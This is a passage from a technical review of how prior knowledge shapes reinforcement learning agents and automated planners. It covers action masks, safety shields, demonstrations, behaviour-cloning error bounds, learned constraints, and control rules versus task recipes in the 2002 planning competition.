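Rewarding the agent for random choices guarantees every action a minimum probability, but the guarantee is weak. The minimum is exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β the weight of the randomness bonus and γ the discount factor. With r = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero.

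Zabounidis and colleagues measured the suppression in *Craftax*, a survival game with 43 actions. Untrained agents chose "descend" at a staircase with probability of about 0.023. Without a mask, the probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. During that time the agents could not reach the deeper floors of the dungeon. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a small *MiniHack* task in which agents must open doors along a corridor, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

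### Early gains and final performance

Agents needed less experience with the masks in both games, but the final result changed much less. In the *MiniHack* task, agents with the most elaborate of three network designs needed 84% of their training to reach a return of 1.0 without a mask and 63% with one. These figures are averages over four runs each, with a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points. Agents with a simpler recurrent network needed 29% without a mask and 16% with one. Each network reached the same final return whether or not it had trained with a mask.

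In *Craftax*, agents with the most elaborate network ended with a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The simplest network gained more, from 26.9 to 30.4. In an older version of the game, the most elaborate network did slightly better without a mask (19.2) than with one (18.9).

Abel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simplified version of *Pong*. They added a large negative reward for moving the paddle too fast, and for some agents a program also blocked these moves. After 400,000 actions, the agents without the block performed nearly as well as those with it, but their total return over training was about five times worse. That difference matters if mistakes during training do real damage, even when the final policies are equally good.

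Masks can also help when they remove a relatively small share of the actions. In one task in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), where actions are continuous quantities such as forces, the masks left 70% of the possible actions on average, and agents still reached high rewards much faster than agents without masks. But with a simulated two-legged walker, the agent without a mask did slightly better, and it almost always used actions that the mask would have excluded.

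Demonstrations can also speed up learning but weaken the final policy. *Efficiently Training On-Policy Actor-Critic Networks in Robotic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used them to guide exploration in four simulated movement tasks. Sample efficiency improved by 10% to 20%, but in two of the tasks the final policy was weaker than without demonstrations. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the agents stayed too close to the demonstrated behaviour.

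Prior knowledge affects the final policy most when an agent without it never starts learning, as in the electricity task and on the larger strategy-game maps. Even there, the length of training matters. The strategy-game agents had only 500,000 steps, while the *Craftax* agents needed more than 100 million frames to recover from suppression.

### Masks that make an agent try more

A mask can also make an agent explore more widely. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) trained two language models to choose chess moves, using a mask that removes moves the model has already tried.

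Their training method samples a group of answers to the same position and scores each one by comparing it with the rest of the group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If every answer names the same move, all the rewards are equal and the group provides nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore list the permitted moves in the prompt. If no answer names the move a chess engine rates best, a program deletes the moves already tried from the list and samples a new group, repeating until the best move appears or the budget runs out. The model receives a penalty for choosing a move that is not on the list.

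Both models solved more of 10,000 puzzles that were new to them with this procedure than with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same number of sampled answers. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the mask than the 7-billion-parameter model did without it. The masked models also played better moves on average in full games.

The ban on a move lasts only until the program goes on to another position, and the move may be a good one. The mask helps by making the model compare alternatives, which is a different benefit from sparing an agent useless actions. The procedure also relies on knowledge of the right answer, since the engine scores every legal move and its top-scoring move determines when the procedure stops.

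Ordinary advice can broaden exploration too. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Some received advice about every cell, and others only about the holes and the goal, which together make up 20% of the cells. Both groups explored more cells than agents without advice, probably because avoiding the holes let them survive long enough to see more of the lake. The agents with less advice learned some key decisions better, such as those near the start and the goal.

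### Masks and teachers on the same task

Very few experiments test masks and demonstrations on the same task. The chess study comes close, because it includes a model trained to imitate selected good answers. That model did worse than the masked models, but it also did worse than reinforcement learning without the extra mask, so the result is more evidence against that form of imitation than evidence for masks.

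*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) provides the closest comparison. Its agents defend a simulated computer network. The teacher, another agent that has trained for 100 episodes, recommends an action in each state. The researchers passed on this advice in four ways, and in the first three listed below they withdrew it early in training. They ran each version ten times for 500 episodes.

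| How the agent received the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra loss for departing from the recommended action | Reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, compared with episode 110 without a teacher |
| Mask on all other actions | Started with a reward of about 50, then dropped to about 40 as the mask faded |
| Bonus of 2.5 for the recommended action | No noticeable improvement |
| Recommendation added to the agent's input | No noticeable improvement |

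Tholl and colleagues rank the extra loss first and the mask second. The mask is also a prescription, because it suppresses everything the teacher did not recommend. The experiment therefore compares four ways of giving the agent the same prescriptive advice, and the difference between the loss and the mask does not show that prescriptions beat prohibitions.

An extra loss makes the recommended action more likely at every update, even if the agent has never tried it. A bonus has no effect until the agent happens to choose that action, just as a penalty has no effect until the agent makes the mistake. A mask that leaves a single action gives good results immediately, but the policy may learn very little because the policy gradient for a chosen action is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the action's probability. When the mask raises p to 1, the gradient is zero.

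The saving also looks smaller when the teacher's training is included. The teacher took 100 episodes to train and the student needed about 20 more to match it, while an agent without a teacher reached the same level in 110. So the method saves experience only if a teacher already exists or can train several students. By about episode 180, the agents without a teacher had also caught up with those trained with the extra loss.

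*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) tests masks and a curriculum (a planned series of increasingly difficult tasks) on agents learning to defend industrial control systems. Masked agents' performance levelled off far sooner on each task, so the researchers could move them to harder tasks earlier. Agents with both performed best.

In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026), a plan of subtasks supplies both a shaped reward and a mask. On the most complex task, with four subtasks, agents with both succeeded in at least 80% of attempts, while agents without the mask succeeded in at most 70%. In a task where a robot picks up and places objects, agents with only the shaped reward sometimes did better, because the mask can rule out a better solution.

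The choice of masking method can matter as much as the choice between masking and another approach. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to route connections through optical networks. When the researchers replaced their masking method with a more common one, training failed on both networks they tried, and the agent turned away several times as many connections as a simple rule of thumb did. A result for one kind of mask may therefore not apply to others.

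### Adding a shield to recorded behaviour

Prohibitions can also supplement recorded behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything itself. One standard algorithm copies the recorded probability of any action that appears no more than a few times in a given state, and changes only the probabilities of the other actions. If the recorded behaviour was dangerous in some rare situation, the new policy will therefore be dangerous there too.

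*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield to this algorithm and to another that avoids actions with uncertain outcomes. The shield removes risky actions from both the recorded behaviour and the improved policy. The designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible to build it. Like the robust shields described earlier, this one is based on the worst case within the range of probabilities consistent with the data.

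The researchers used four simulated tasks and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In most of the tasks, the recordings came from an even mix of sensible and random behaviour. Shielded agents generally did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, but the two groups performed similarly with large datasets. The difference was greatest in a *Pacman* maze with about 118,000 states. There, the ten worst of the 1,000 shielded runs had a better average result than the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

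The shielded agents had one advantage in this comparison: their designer gave them knowledge that the other agents did not receive. The comparison shows what a prohibition adds to recorded behaviour, but not whether recording better behaviour would have helped as much.

On a slippery frozen lake, the agents with little data learned policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The way the program calculates its ranges suggests why. If the data contain N examples of an action in a state, the range extends on either side of the estimate by

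√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where δ is the accepted chance of error for one transition. The lake has 64 cells, four actions and up to three outcomes per action, so the program divides a total error of 10% among as many as 768 transitions. With ten examples, the range extends by 0.69 on either side, which for most transitions leaves almost any probability possible. With a hundred, it still extends by 0.22. A route past a hole then looks dangerous even if it is fairly safe. The unshielded agents did no better with so little data, since they also failed to reach the goal and sometimes fell into the holes.

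More data narrowed the ranges and let the shielded agents reach the goal, but in some tasks it also made the shielded version of the recorded behaviour worse. The researchers used the same risk threshold throughout, one that worked well with small datasets. As the ranges narrowed, more actions passed the threshold, including some from the recorded behaviour that the shield had correctly blocked before.

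## What remains when the mask, shield or teacher is removed

In a simulator, a mask or shield can use the agent's exact state, but a physical robot may not have such reliable state information. A human teacher isn't always available either. Without this support, the agent has only what it has learned, which may be much less than its training results suggest.

### Why a mask can leave the agent ignorant

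A mask keeps a forbidden action out of the policy-gradient update, so the agent gets no evidence that the action is bad. In the cell above the left-hand lava, for example, "down" is masked and all four logits start at 0. Masked updates change only the three permitted logits and leave their sum unchanged. After some training, those logits might be 4 for right and −2 each for up and left. With the mask on, the agent then goes right 99.5% of the time.

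Without the mask, "down" still has its starting logit of 0, which is now higher than the logits for up and left. The agent steps into the lava on 1.8% of visits, but makes the harmless moves up and left on only 0.2% each. The five-move route passes all three places where the agent can step into lava, so it would fall in about once every 19 episodes. More training would reduce the risk by raising the logit for right, but "down" would remain the second most likely move.

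### Two tests without the mask

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in their strategy game and then switched the mask off. With the mask on, the agents had earned a return of 40 on every map.

| Map | Return without the mask | Share of choices that were valid units | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 32% | 2% |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 17% | 0.8% |
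| 24×24 | 17.4 | 25% | 0.3% |

The third column is calculated from the counts of invalid choices, assuming that each episode lasted the full 200 steps. These agents had learned something about where their units were. On the largest map, they chose a valid unit about 70 times as often as they would have by chance. On the three larger maps, they also did far better than the agents trained with penalties.

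The number of cells probably explains much of the decline. If training has made the worker's cell 100 times as likely as any one invalid cell, the agent picks the worker 88% of the time on the smallest map, which has 14 invalid cells. On the largest map, which has 574, it picks the worker only 15% of the time.

Agents trained by Zabounidis and colleagues did much worse. In *Craftax*, their return fell from 45.6 with the true mask to −0.9 without it. The game subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. Agents with either of two simpler networks also fell to −0.9. In the *MiniHack* corridor, returns fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

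The difference probably depends more on which decisions the mask covered. The share of actions masked cannot explain it, since 5 to 8 of the 43 actions in *Craftax* (12% to 19%) are valid in a typical state, far more than the 0.3% of cells on the largest strategy-game map. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and of attack target, so their agents still had to learn which orders made sense. The *Craftax* mask covered every action, and its rules can be harder to work out than whether a cell contains a unit. For example, an agent can go downstairs only after killing eight monsters on the current floor.

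Zabounidis and colleagues also compared the network's internal features, the activity of the last layer before the action scores, in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation between features in the two kinds of state was about 0.8 or higher, so the features did little to distinguish them. Without the mask, the policy would have given "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 even where it was invalid. This may be the suppression effect in reverse. Each success at a staircase raises the action's score in similar states, and the mask blocks the updates that would lower it again. Huang and Ontañón did not measure features, so we don't know whether their agents represented valid and invalid choices more distinctly.

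The two tests also removed the mask in different ways. Huang and Ontañón turned it off. Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the true mask with one predicted by a classifier, but the agents trained only with a mask had no trained classifier, so it is unclear which actions they could choose during the test. Invalid actions in *Craftax* do nothing, so an agent that wasted half its moves on them should still achieve something with the other half. The score of −0.9 could be the result of a faulty mask that blocked useful actions, in which case it exaggerates the harm from turning a mask off.

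### Teaching the agent which actions are valid

As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict the mask. For each action, they add a small classifier that uses the same features as the policy. The true mask still restricts the agent during training, and it also provides the labels for the classifiers. The training loss is the usual PPO loss plus ten times the classification loss. In deployment, the program masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

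Some classification errors matter much more than others. If the classifier wrongly forbids an action that the agent would almost never choose, the policy hardly changes. If it forbids "descend" at a staircase, the agent cannot progress. The researchers therefore weight each action's classification loss by

π(a|s) × |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|,

where π is the policy without a mask, π_true is the policy with the true mask and π_pred is the policy with the predicted one. The weight is largest when the agent is likely to choose the action and the two masks disagree about it. The table shows how this affected agents with the most elaborate network in *Craftax*.

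| Training | Return with true masks | Return with predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, without this weighting | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, with this weighting | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With the weighted loss, the correlation between features in valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4, and the classifiers were right 99% of the time. But with 43 actions and an independent 1% chance of error on each, about 35% of states would still contain at least one mistake, so it helps to concentrate training on the mistakes that matter.

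Agents that trained without a mask reached a return of 43.9 and needed neither a mask nor a classifier after training. In a separate test, agents trained with the classifier but no mask did as well with predicted masks as agents trained with both. So if the true mask is unavailable in deployment, masked training seems to speed up learning but not improve the final policy. The classifier is more useful when the true mask stays available, where it raised the return from 45.6 to 48.8.

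The method also needs a correct mask throughout training. It therefore suits a robot that trains in a simulator, where the program can identify the valid actions, and then moves to hardware, where identifying them takes a lot of computation.

### When a cloned agent leaves the demonstrated path

An agent trained by behaviour cloning has the opposite gap in its knowledge. It knows what its teacher did only in states the teacher visited, so one mistake can lead to more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these errors compound and proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

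Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a simple form. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, then over T steps

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is 100. The total cost over 100 steps can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. The clone's actual extra cost depends on when it makes mistakes and whether it can recover.

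| Pattern of errors | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Certain error on the first step, no recovery | 100 |
| 1% chance of an error on each step, no recovery | 37 |
| 1% chance of an error on each step, immediate recovery | 1 |

All three clones have an average error rate of 0.01 in the teacher's states. The first makes its single error on the first step and stays off the demonstrated path for the whole episode. The second has made at least one error by step t with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this probability over 100 steps gives 37. The third returns to the demonstrated path immediately after an error, so its mistakes grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

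Ross and colleagues prove a linear bound, uTε, for agents with a low error rate in the states they visit themselves. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher, u is at most 1, so the bound in the example is one extra mistake. On a cliff road, where a single error can ruin the rest of the journey, u can be as large as T, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

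Cloning measures the agent's error rate only in the states the teacher demonstrated, not in those the agent reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The agent first learns from demonstrations and then acts for itself. The teacher labels the states it reaches with the actions it should have taken, and the agent trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, the data include the agent's typical mistakes and how to correct them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* But the teacher must keep labelling new states during training, so the agent needs the teacher for longer in order to become more independent later.

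### When longer tasks do not make cloning harder

The quadratic bound long seemed to show that cloning was unsuitable for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning's suitability for these tasks depends on the conditions. The paper studies the usual cloning loss, −log p, and counts mistakes per episode instead of per step.

If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the clone and the teacher behave identically until their first disagreement. The probability that they disagree during an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement can reduce the episode's total reward by at most R, the range of the total reward. If they disagree in 1% of episodes, the clone loses at most 1% of R on average, which is 1 point in a 100-step task with up to 1 point per step.

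This is consistent with the older result. A clone that errs independently on 1% of *steps* disagrees with its teacher in 63% of 100-step episodes. What is new in the proof is the comparison of whole episodes. Foster and colleagues combine it with a standard guarantee for maximum-likelihood estimation, which means choosing the candidate policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Minimising −log p does exactly this. The guarantee depends on the number of demonstrations and candidates, but not on the length of the task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's loss is no more than

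8R × ln(2N/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of candidate policies. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, about 8,500 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to 1 point on every step, R equals the number of steps, so the loss grows linearly.

The guarantee requires one of the candidates to match the teacher exactly and the agent to use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If the agent has to learn a separate rule for each step, the loss can still grow quadratically when every step is rewarded. The same tasks can also require a quadratically growing number of demonstrations if the teacher acts at random. When the conditions for the linear result hold, asking the teacher further questions gives no general advantage.

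Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*, after scaling rewards so that task length did not affect the total reward. The walker's loss did not depend on task length, and in *BeamRider* the loss fell slightly as the task got longer.

### Continuous actions and imperfect teachers

These guarantees rely on the clone matching the teacher's actions exactly. That is possible when the agent picks a word or a chess move, but a robot that chooses a force will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

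The result applies even to systems that settle down on their own after a disturbance. The demonstrations may fit two different systems, and imitating the teacher closely enough for one can destabilise the other. In the simulation, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy. The proof covers smooth policies that choose a fixed action in each state or add the same random noise everywhere. More complex policies can avoid the problem, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. If the system is unstable, however, some tasks will produce exponentially growing errors for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

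*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that when actions are rounded to a fixed set of values, the worst-case loss still grows at least linearly with the number of steps, partly because of limited data and partly because of the rounding.

Many robots now use action chunking, predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before choosing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this as a remedy for compounding error. Newer experiments suggest chunking also helps for other reasons. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Robots that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did at least as well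 as robots that carried out whole chunks.

Lazzati and colleagues found that predicting from past observations reduces compounding error and also fits human demonstrators better, because people's actions depend on more than what they see at that moment. In some other settings, this explained only part of the benefit. Chunking also trains the robot to predict each action from observations of different ages, which makes it behave like a group of models that correct one another's errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest set, which had 100 demonstrations.

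Imperfect teachers cause a separate problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a teacher that usually acts well but sometimes picks an action at random. A teacher that errs on 10% of steps completes 100 steps without a mistake only about once in 38,000 attempts. If an agent learns only from recordings, the number it needs to perform as well as the teacher would without errors may grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the agent can ask the teacher about states the agent itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

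They tested this on language models that learned arithmetic and mathematical reasoning from another model. Their interactive method was competitive with training on recordings when the teacher was clean, and did much better when the teacher was noisy. A fixed set of demonstrations can also be inadequate if the student cannot represent the teacher's policy. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that recent theory finds this limit even in one-step tasks.

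### Learning from refusals

DAgger fills gaps in a clone's knowledge by querying a teacher. An agent behind a post-shield can get information more easily, because it can learn something about what to avoid from each blocked action. Standard Q-learning makes poor use of this information.

Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) explain why in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. When a system rejects an action, the agent stays in the same state and receives no reward, so Q-learning values the action at the discount factor, γ, times the best value in that state. On the lava grid, if "down" were blocked without a penalty, its value would be 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Up and left are worth 0.66, so the agent would learn to prefer a forbidden move to two permitted ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, more typical of deep Q-learning, the forbidden move would be valued almost as highly as the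 best one.

They add a loss that pushes the value of a rejected action below the value of every valid action by a margin of 0.1. In the example, "down" would have to fall from 0.73 to 0.56. This is the counterpart of the margin loss that Hester and colleagues used to push the value of a demonstrated action above the others. The agent usually tries only one action each time it visits a state, so a second network learns from past rejections to predict which of the other actions are valid.

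Seurin and colleagues tested this in a maze with 15 actions, where the colour of each room determined which three were valid. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit only 20% of the time. In a text adventure with 46 commands, it succeeded about half the time. The extra loss raised the success rate and reduced forbidden attempts in both tasks. The loss changes the action values, so the agent should keep some of what it learned about forbidden actions if the system stops rejecting them. The researchers did not test this because the system kept rejecting them throughout the experiments.

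### Learning the constraint itself

Another option is to learn the prohibition as a separate component. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a network to produce limits on an agent's movement from examples of good and bad actions. A person guided the agent through a maze 500 times, which provided 7,228 good examples. The researchers generated 15,994 bad examples from moves that ended in failure and from the person's moves in reverse.

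For each state, the network outputs two linear limits. A good action must satisfy both limits, and a bad action must break at least one. Suppose the limits are 0.05 to the right and 0.08 upwards. A bad move of 0.03 right and 0.02 up satisfies them with 0.02 and 0.06 to spare. The loss is the smaller margin, 0.02, so training tightens the limit on moving right. For a good move, the loss is the largest amount by which it breaks a limit. A program then replaces any forbidden move with the nearest permitted one.

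An agent trained with these limits started and finished with higher rewards than one without them. The limits covered more than safety, though. Labelling the reverse of a person's move as bad teaches the network which way the target lies, so this "prohibition" also contains a prescription.

Pham and colleagues also developed a version that needs no human examples. When the agent reaches a state whose safety is uncertain, a second agent starts from there and tries to survive for a set number of steps. The action that led to that state counts as good if the second agent succeeds and bad if it fails several times. In tests with randomly placed obstacles, the constraint network received the distance to obstacles in eight directions. The agent could learn to reach its target even when its policy received no information about obstacles. The constraints had to work for new layouts, but the kind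 of task stayed the same.

### Inferring constraints and moving them to new tasks

Demonstrations can reveal a constraint even without bad examples if the observer knows what the demonstrator wants. Suppose an observer of the lava grid knows where the goal is but not where the lava is. The direct route along the bottom row takes three moves, but the demonstrator takes five moves through the middle row. The observer can infer that the second cell, the third cell or both are forbidden, but not which, because the shortest allowed route takes five moves in each case. The observer could even conclude that every move off the demonstrated path is forbidden, which would turn the constraint into a prescription.

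Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. A common claim is that learned constraints transfer to new tasks better than learned rewards, because safety rules often stay the same when the goal changes. Pham and colleagues do not test this claim, since they neither compare their constraints with a learned reward nor try them on a different kind of task. The argument for the claim is still fairly strong in some cases.

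Suppose an observer has learned that lava carries a penalty of 200, and each move out of a cell above the lava has a 1% chance of dropping the agent in. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the seven-move detour has a return of 0.53, while the five-move route has an expected return of about −2.4. If a new task raises the goal reward to 100, the detour returns 53 and the risky route has an expected return of 61, so an agent using the same learned penalty takes the risk. A constraint that limits the total risk to 1% would rule out the risky route in both tasks. The better choice depends on whether the designer wants the agent to accept more risk for a larger reward.

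The advantage disappears if the constraint is wrong. Suppose the observer decides that only the third cell of the bottom row is forbidden, and the goal then moves to the third cell of the middle row. The agent can reach it in three moves by going right, up and right. This route looks as good as going up first, but its first move takes the agent into lava. A learned reward could make the same mistake, because the original demonstration did not give enough information to rule it out.

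A designer can also split a learned reward into one part for the goal and one for the lava, and replace only the goal part. Much of the benefit people attribute to constraints may therefore come from keeping the two parts separate.

The mask-removal experiments suggest that an agent trained under an enforced constraint may learn little of it, so the designer should move the constraint network or shield to the new task along with the policy. The rule also transfers better if it is expressed as an outcome to avoid instead of a list of banned moves. If the floor becomes slippery, a ban on moving down when lava is below no longer keeps the agent safe, because it can also slip into the lava while moving sideways. A shield built from the rule "never enter lava" needs only an updated model of the environment.

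## Pruning rules and recipes in automated planning

An automated planner starts with a model of its environment, which a shield also needs. The model lists the facts that hold in the initial state and, for every action, the conditions it requires and the facts it changes. The planner uses it to work out a complete plan before acting. Because the planner does not learn from rewards, prior knowledge reduces the search it has to do rather than the number of trials. In a 2002 competition, planners that used prohibitions and one that used prescriptions attempted the same problems, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two forms.

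### Why forward search explodes

Forward search tries every action possible in the initial state, then every action possible in each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. A standard test is the blocks world, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can take only a clear block, one with nothing on top. Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements, and ten blocks have about 59 million.

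Suppose B stands on C, E stands on A, and D stands alone. The goal is a tower with D on A, A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six moves: unstack E, put it down, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up D and stack it on A. Each state along the way allows three or four moves, and a planner choosing among them at random would produce this plan about once in 1,728 attempts.

Someone who knows the blocks world knows to build each tower from the bottom up. Nau (2012), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, contrasts two ways to give a planner such a recipe. Control rules, the counterpart of action masks, prune every action that does not fit the recipe, while a hierarchical task network describes the actions and subtasks that do.

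### The good-tower rule

*Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) presents the planner TLPlan, whose control rules are formulas of temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe a whole sequence of states.

Their blocks-world rule uses the idea of a good tower, one that can stay as it is while the planner reaches the goal. The top block must be clear, and the goal must not require the hand to hold it. The goal must not place the bottom block on another block. Wherever one block rests on another, the goal must not put the upper one on a different block or on the table, put a different block on the lower one, or require the lower one to be clear or in the hand. A tower that fails any of these conditions is bad. A tower of blocks that do not appear in the goal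 meets them all, so it is good.

The rule has three clauses, which apply in every state:

1. If a tower is good, its top block must still be clear in the next state, or have a block on it that extends the good tower.
2. If a tower is bad, its top block must have nothing on it in the next state.
3. If a block on the table belongs on another block, and that block is not yet the top of a good tower, the hand must not be holding the first block in the next state.

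The table follows the rule through the five-block example.

| State | Removed by clause 1 | Removed by clause 2 | Removed by clause 3 | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unstack B | | Pick up D | Unstack E |
| Holding E | Stack E on B | Stack E on A or D | | Put E down |
| E on the table | Unstack B, pick up E | | Pick up D | Pick up A |
| Holding A | Stack A on E | Stack A on D | | Stack A on B, put A down |
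| A on B | Unstack A, pick up E | | | Pick up D |
| Holding D | Stack D on E | | | Stack D on A, put D down |

The rule removes 13 of the 21 possible moves. In each of the two states where it leaves a choice, one of the moves only puts back the block just picked up. A planner that chose at random among the remaining moves would find the six-move plan a quarter of the time.

### Discarding a partial plan early

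TLPlan checks partial plans against the rule, using a procedure called progression. A complete plan is easy to check, but by then the planner has already done the search. In each state, TLPlan rewrites the rule's formula into the condition that the rest of the plan must meet. It replaces any part about the current state with "true" or "false", and "next f" with f. It turns "always f" into the progressed form of f together with "always f", so the same test applies in later states.

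In the example's starting state, progression produces four conditions for the next state: B is clear or has the right block on it, nothing is on E, nothing is on D, and the hand is not holding D. If the planner then tries picking up D, the last condition is false, so the whole formula is false. The planner discards this partial plan and every continuation of it.

Progression never discards a partial plan that could still satisfy the rule, but it also keeps some that cannot. A condition such as "eventually f" can stay open indefinitely, just as a shield cannot detect from a finite delay that a drone will never arrive. Bacchus and Kabanza also show that pruning is safe if the underlying search is complete and at least one plan obeys the rule, since the planner will then still find a plan.

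With the rule, TLPlan solved random problems with 100 blocks in about eight minutes on a 200 MHz computer, while the other planners tested reached their limit at 11 or 12 blocks. Its plans were at most twice as long as the shortest possible. A slower search that guarantees the shortest plan solved problems with 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average with the rule, but could manage only about six blocks without it. In another test, a briefcase carries objects between places, and the rules are four bans, such as not moving the briefcase to an irrelevant location. TLPlan planned the collection of seven objects in 0.07 seconds. A leading planner without such rules had found no plan after three hours.

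An older planner, PRODIGY, had 11 rules for the blocks world. Bacchus and Kabanza print two of them, both prescriptions. One makes PRODIGY work first on emptying the hand if that is a candidate goal and the hand is holding a block. PRODIGY solved none of Bacchus and Kabanza's random problems with more than nine blocks. They criticise its rules because writing them requires understanding the planner's internal choices, whereas the good-tower rule mentions only blocks. The two planners also search differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prescribing.

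### A recipe for travelling

A hierarchical task network starts with a task instead of a goal. Each recipe, called a method, gives the conditions under which it applies and the subtasks that complete the task. The planner keeps splitting tasks until only basic actions remain, and if a method fails, it goes back and tries another.

In an example from Nau, a traveller with $20 wants to reach a park eight miles from home, and the planner has two methods, walking and taking a taxi. Walking requires a distance of at most two miles, so the planner rejects it. A taxi costs $1.50 plus $0.50 per mile, or $5.50 for this trip, which the traveller can afford. The planner splits the taxi method into calling the taxi, riding to the park and paying the driver. The traveller arrives with $14.50. The planner never considers riding anywhere else, because no method includes it.

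*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) describes a planner of this kind and its recipe for ZenoTravel, a competition task in which aircraft carry people between cities. If the person is already at the destination, the planner does nothing. Otherwise it chooses a plane, brings it to the person's city if necessary, boards the person, flies to the destination and lets the person off. The planner can interleave the steps for different people, so one plane can collect several passengers.

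*TALplanner in the Third International Planning Competition* (Kvarnström and Magnusson, 2011) describes the control rules that TALplanner, a planner inspired by TLPlan, used for the same task. The rules let people board a plane only if they need to travel, and leave it only in their destination city. A plane may fly to a city only if there is a reason to go there, such as a passenger to drop off or collect.

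Both the recipe and the rules keep each passenger on one plane for the whole journey. Kvarnström and Magnusson point out that their rule can exclude the best plan, since passengers who change planes may all arrive sooner. The restriction is harder to notice in the recipe because it comes from a missing step.

### The 2002 competition

Three of the fourteen planners in the 2002 International Planning Competition used hand-written knowledge about each domain, or type of task. SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, TLPlan 894 and TALplanner 610. All three were generally much faster than most of the planners without such knowledge. SHOP2 was usually the slowest of the three, although it was consistently the fastest in one version of a satellite-scheduling domain. No planner always produced the best plans.

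This account comes from SHOP2's developers, Nau and colleagues, who do not claim that the results favour recipes. They write that control rules identify the parts of the search to avoid, that recipes identify the parts to explore, and that it is hard to tell which is more effective. The difference of five problems between SHOP2 and TLPlan is too small to settle the question. TALplanner's total is lower partly because Kvarnström and Magnusson skipped the numeric versions of the domains, for which they had no time to write rules.

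Plan quality also depends on how much effort goes into writing the rules. Kvarnström and Magnusson improved their ZenoTravel rules by running the planner, looking for foolish moves and adding or changing a rule to prevent them. The table gives the totals for 20 problems after each change.

| Latest change to the rules | Actions | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planes fly only to cities where they have a reason to go | 7,164 | 618 |
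| Planes go to their own final city only after everyone has arrived | 7,006 | 575 |
| They may also go once everyone else is aboard a plane | 6,918 | 564 |
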